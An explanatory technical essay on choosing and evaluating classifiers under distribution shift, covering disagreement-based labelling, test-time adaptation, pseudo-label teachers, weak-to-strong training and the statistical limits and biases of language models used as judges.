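A few labels from the new distribution can show which of two classifiers is more accurate there when ID accuracy can't. If the classifiers give the same answer on an example, they are both right or both wrong, so the example adds nothing to the difference between their accuracies. We therefore need labels only for the examples where they disagree, which we can find by comparing their predictions on unlabeled data.

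Suppose two candidate classifiers, A and B, disagree on 12% of the shifted images. Only A is right on 6% of all the images, only B is right on 4%, and they give different wrong answers on the remaining 2%. A is therefore two percentage points more accurate. Ranking them correctly with about 98% probability takes roughly 1,000 labels on randomly chosen images, but only about 120 on images chosen at random from those where they disagree. Labeling only disagreements reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about one divided by the share of images on which the classifiers disagree.

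Models that make similar mistakes disagree less, so ranking them takes fewer labels. If A alone is right on 2.5% of the images and B alone on 0.5%, the gap is again two points, but A is right on five out of six of these images. Labeling seven of them then gives a 98% chance of ranking the models correctly. These labels don't measure how accurate either model is on the images where they agree, so they can't show whether the better model is good enough to use.

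When there are many candidates, one also has to decide which disagreements to label first. The method in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) needed labels for 13% of the ImageNet examples to find the best of 102 pretrained models with 90% confidence. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) addresses the same problem with a statistical model that has a single parameter, which relates the unknown best model's answers to the true labels.

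In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) also use the candidates' consensus as evidence about the right answers. After each label, they revise their estimate of which model is best. On 26 tasks, this reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by upwards of 70% compared with the previous best method. A robust candidate that disagrees with a mistaken majority would presumably start at a disadvantage, but true labels can correct the error, which is not possible when using agreement alone.

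If no labels are available and ID accuracy is uninformative, the candidates' predictions may still help. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, ranked models by how confident their predictions are, how evenly those predictions are spread over the classes, and scores that combine the two. The best combined score was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities. The table gives rank correlations with true OOD accuracy. ATC is the thresholded-confidence method from the previous section.

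| Shifted test set | Confidence (ATC) | Spread over classes | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| iWildCam | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Confidence fails on the noisy images and on Camelyon17, where ID accuracy is also a poor guide. A network that fails under a shift often gives most inputs the same few labels, and can do so confidently, so the spread of its predictions across classes reveals the failure. This works best when the classes are about equally common. When Deng and colleagues used such scores to estimate one model's accuracy on different test sets, the scores became unreliable under severe class imbalance. Neither their comparison nor Yu and colleagues' benchmark includes ranking by ID accuracy.

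### Test-time adaptation and the line

One can also adapt a model to the new data instead of choosing among fixed models. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model using the unlabelled examples it has to classify. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using means and variances stored during training. The simplest method, BN_Adapt, replaces the stored values with the means and variances of the new data. TENT also adjusts a few parameters in the same layers to make the network's predictions more confident. Other methods train on pseudo-labels, which are a model's predictions treated as true labels.

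Adaptation can also produce a linear trend on shifts that lacked one. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested seven methods on more than 30 architectures and nine shifts. The shifts were corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, along with CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW. On Camelyon17, TENT raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the two R² values were 0.18 and 0.39 before adaptation (the paper is inconsistent about which is which) and about 1 afterwards.

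Miller and colleagues' Gaussian theory may explain why, since it gives an exact line when a shift only rescales the class means and the noise. Kim, Sun and colleagues checked this condition for the noisy CIFAR-10 images, using the features that enter each network's final layer. The cosine similarity between the class means before and after the shift, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.69 without adaptation and 0.99 with BN_Adapt. The similarity of the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97.

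The amount of rescaling also predicts the slope of the line. For BN_Adapt, the predicted slope was 0.751 and the measured slope was 0.758. The match was looser for networks saved at different points in training, with a predicted slope of 0.782 and a measured slope of 0.838. This is good evidence, but not proof, that adaptation turns a complicated shift into something close to a rescaling, because the theorem concerns classifiers that share one set of features and each deep network has its own.

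Adaptation can bring networks closer to a line without preventing a large drop in accuracy. On ImageNet images with shot noise, adapted networks lie close to a line but still lose about 40 points of accuracy. On ImageNetV2 and FMoW, where networks were already close to a line, adaptation didn't raise OOD accuracy and sometimes lowered it, but the networks stayed on a line. So a user can predict from the line when adaptation will be useless or harmful.

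### Choosing adaptation settings without labels

Adaptation methods are sensitive to their settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. Tuning these normally requires labels from the new distribution. Kim, Sun and colleagues found that networks adapted by one method with different settings tend to lie on the same line. They therefore adapted each network to the shifted data, measured its accuracy on labelled ID data while it adapted, and kept the setting with the highest ID accuracy.

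The table shows how many points of OOD accuracy this choice lost with TENT relative to the best available setting. For comparison, it includes IM, a common label-free score that rewards confident predictions spread over many classes.

| Shift | Loss when choosing by ID accuracy | Loss when choosing by IM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 4.0 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.34 | 1.62 |
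| Camelyon17 | 0.62 | 23.52 |

A few of the losses with other scores exceeded 40 points, so just avoiding the worst settings helps a lot. Choosing by ID accuracy avoided them on every shift. Its largest loss was 9.7 points, when choosing the learning rate for corrupted ImageNet images. Networks trained with very small learning rates, such as 0.00001, were off the line there, probably because they had hardly adapted.

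Each adaptation method has its own line, so ID accuracy alone can't show which method is best. Kim, Sun and colleagues therefore estimated OOD accuracy with ALine, and the estimates ranked five methods correctly on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Adaptation also made ALine much more accurate on Camelyon17, where TENT reduced the average error of ALine-D from 13.5 points to 2.3. Adaptation made almost no difference to ALine's accuracy on iWildCam.

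The linear fit improved less when adaptation did not change the features. T3A, which changes only the final layer, gave an R² of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement on the noisy CIFAR-10 images, while BN_Adapt gave 0.99 for both. The fit also improved less consistently for networks that use layer normalization, as many transformers do. The approach needs ID data at the time of adaptation, although 5% of the original ID data worked nearly as well as all of it. It is also of little use when images arrive one at a time, because most of the successful methods need a batch to estimate means and variances.

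### What a teacher can correct

The model being adapted, the student, can learn from its own pseudo-labels or from those of another model, the teacher. The student and the teacher can each be right or wrong on a given example, and the table shows two invented cases in which both have 70% accuracy on the shifted data.

| | Different mistakes, teacher right | Different mistakes, teacher wrong | Similar mistakes, teacher right | Similar mistakes, teacher wrong |
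|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student right | 49% | 21% | 65% | 5% |
| Student wrong | 21% | 9% | 5% | 25% |

The student gets 30 of every hundred examples wrong. A teacher with different mistakes labels 21 of those 30 correctly. A teacher with similar mistakes labels only five correctly, and on most of the other 25 it gives the same wrong answer as the student. This second case isn't extreme, since the two models are about as similar as two ResNet-50 networks trained from different random starting weights.

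Copying every answer would leave the student at 70% in both cases, because the teacher's good corrections would be cancelled out by its errors on examples that the student gets right. The student improves only if it accepts good corrections more often than bad ones, for example by using only the teacher's most confident answers. If it accepts 80% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones, it gains 12.6 points from the first teacher and 3 from the second.

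A model trained on its own predictions gets no corrections on any single example, but it can still improve, because training on its confident predictions changes its weights and therefore its predictions on examples it was unsure about. Kim, Sun and colleagues reported that updating the normalization statistics, without using any predictions, lowered the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 31.4% to 16.9%. TENT, which also uses the network's own predictions, lowered it only slightly further, to 15.4%. On corrupted ImageNet images, the same two steps lowered the error from 80.4% to 69.1% and then to 56.6%, so a model's own predictions can sometimes help a great deal.

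Goel and colleagues used language models to test whether a dissimilar teacher helps more. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on true labels, used them to label new examples, and trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on those labels. They tested this setup, known as weak-to-strong training, with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
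| Large student before training | 75.1% |
| Small teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

The students ended up more accurate than their teachers. They gained more on tasks where teacher and student had been less similar beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects how much better the teacher was.

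They also looked for knowledge that only the teacher could have supplied. On test examples that the teacher got right and a student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute all of this to the teacher, but some of these answers would probably have been right without it, because two training runs of the same model also differ by chance. Training a second student on true labels would show how many.

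The evidence therefore supports choosing a teacher with different training, but more weakly than the first correlation suggests. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation, which would require making a teacher less similar without making it less capable. Nobody yet knows how to do this.

### Language models as judges

Developers often let one language model mark the answers of another instead of paying experts. A judge makes two kinds of mistake, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how they distort the result. Let θ be a model's true accuracy, q₁ the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. Then

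judged accuracy = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every model, this is a straight line with slope q₀ + q₁ − 1. A judge that does better than chance then ranks the models correctly even though its scores are wrong.

Shared mistakes can make a judge rank two models in the wrong order, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of any model's right answers, 20% of a dissimilar model's wrong answers and 50% of a similar model's wrong answers. It would then accept 72.5% of all answers from a dissimilar model that is 75% accurate, but 78% from a similar model that is 70% accurate.

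Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, build on Mania and Sra's observation that better classifiers are mostly right wherever weaker ones are. They prove that a judge can rank models that are better than it in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge marks a model's answer as right if it matches the judge's own. The judge is right on 80% of the questions. Models A and B are right on all of those and on some others, with accuracies of 85% and 90%. Where the judge is wrong, a model matches it only by being wrong too. A is wrong on 15% of the questions, so it scores 80 + 15 = 95%, while B scores 80 + 10 = 90%. The same reversal happens with any set of models that are right on every question the judge gets right and on some others.

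Ordered models are the ideal case for predicting a ranking under a shift, but scoring them against a weaker model's answers reverses their ranking. Collinearity is a relation between accuracies, which are defined by true labels. It justifies comparing models with one another, but not treating one model's answers as correct. A model can lie exactly on the line and still misclassify a third of the examples, and similar models will misclassify mostly the same ones.

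Real judges cause milder versions of this problem. Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models on a public leaderboard using answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, as the answer key. The order changed a lot but wasn't fully reversed. In the study of correlated errors described earlier, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

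Goel and colleagues used nine judges and 39 models to measure how similarity between a judge and a model affects the judge's marking. The models answered 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro in their own words, and each judge marked the answers without seeing the solutions. The researchers calculated similarity and true accuracy from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

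Across all nine judges, the average correlation between similarity and judged accuracy was 0.84. Controlling for true accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so models similar to the judge seem to get an undeserved advantage. However, multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a model answers in its own words, which may explain some of the remaining correlation.

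### How many labels a judge can save

With some true labels, one can measure a judge's bias and subtract it. The usual estimator takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between true score and judged score on a small labelled set. It is unbiased however bad the judge is. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method of this general kind can make n labels worth more than

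n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the true and the judged scores of single answers. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. A judge that is no better than the model it evaluates can therefore at most double the value of the labels, even with unlimited unlabelled questions.

Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and the judge's verdicts are also wrong 10 times in 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and only true labels can show which half. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 1,000 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are equivalent to at most 1,800 labels alone. The gain is smaller for most judges. For example, if the judge accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, ρ² is only about 0.20.

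On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the factor was below two in nearly every case, and often well below. The exception was when flagship models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor a little, to slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

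High agreement between a judge and human experts doesn't avoid the problem. If a judge agrees with experts on 85% of every model's answers, its estimate of a model's accuracy can still be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it can reliably rank only models whose accuracies differ by more than 30 points. A judge can save more expert labels if judging is much easier than answering, as when a program can check a solution, or if the judge is much better than the models it evaluates.

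Labelling only the examples on which two candidates disagree can also reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This method is narrower because it only compares the two candidates. Examples on which they agree are certain not to affect the comparison, since both candidates are right or both are wrong.

Three studies from 2026 found that true labels are still needed even with more judges, other kinds of judge or better-chosen questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and higher correlations among accurate frontier models, even from different companies. With a correlation of 0.21, ten equally accurate judges provide roughly as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, one system seemed significantly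 better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the judges' shared mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) extends the finding to a cheaper kind of judge, called a decision model. Language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The errors of a second decision model, from another vendor, were correlated with those of the language models on six of seven sets of graded answers. Shared training could explain this, but it is also possible that the judges all apply the marking criteria too literally, or that the human markers follow unwritten conventions. If so, some of the "errors" are faults in the criteria or the labels. This objection applies to other studies of judges too.

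Even with true labels, a correction may leave a lot of uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several corrections on pairs of chatbots, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The better corrections' 90% confidence intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should, but were 27 to 30 points wide on average.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested whether choosing an LLM judge's comparisons more carefully helps to find the best few items in a list. With 120 comparisons by a Llama judge, the usual method found 50% of the true top items. Choosing the comparisons more carefully raised this only to 51%, because the answers gave a more precise estimate of the judge's mistaken ranking. Modelling the judge's bias raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%. Choosing examples carefully, such as those on which two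 classifiers disagree, makes each answer more informative but doesn't correct bias in the answers.
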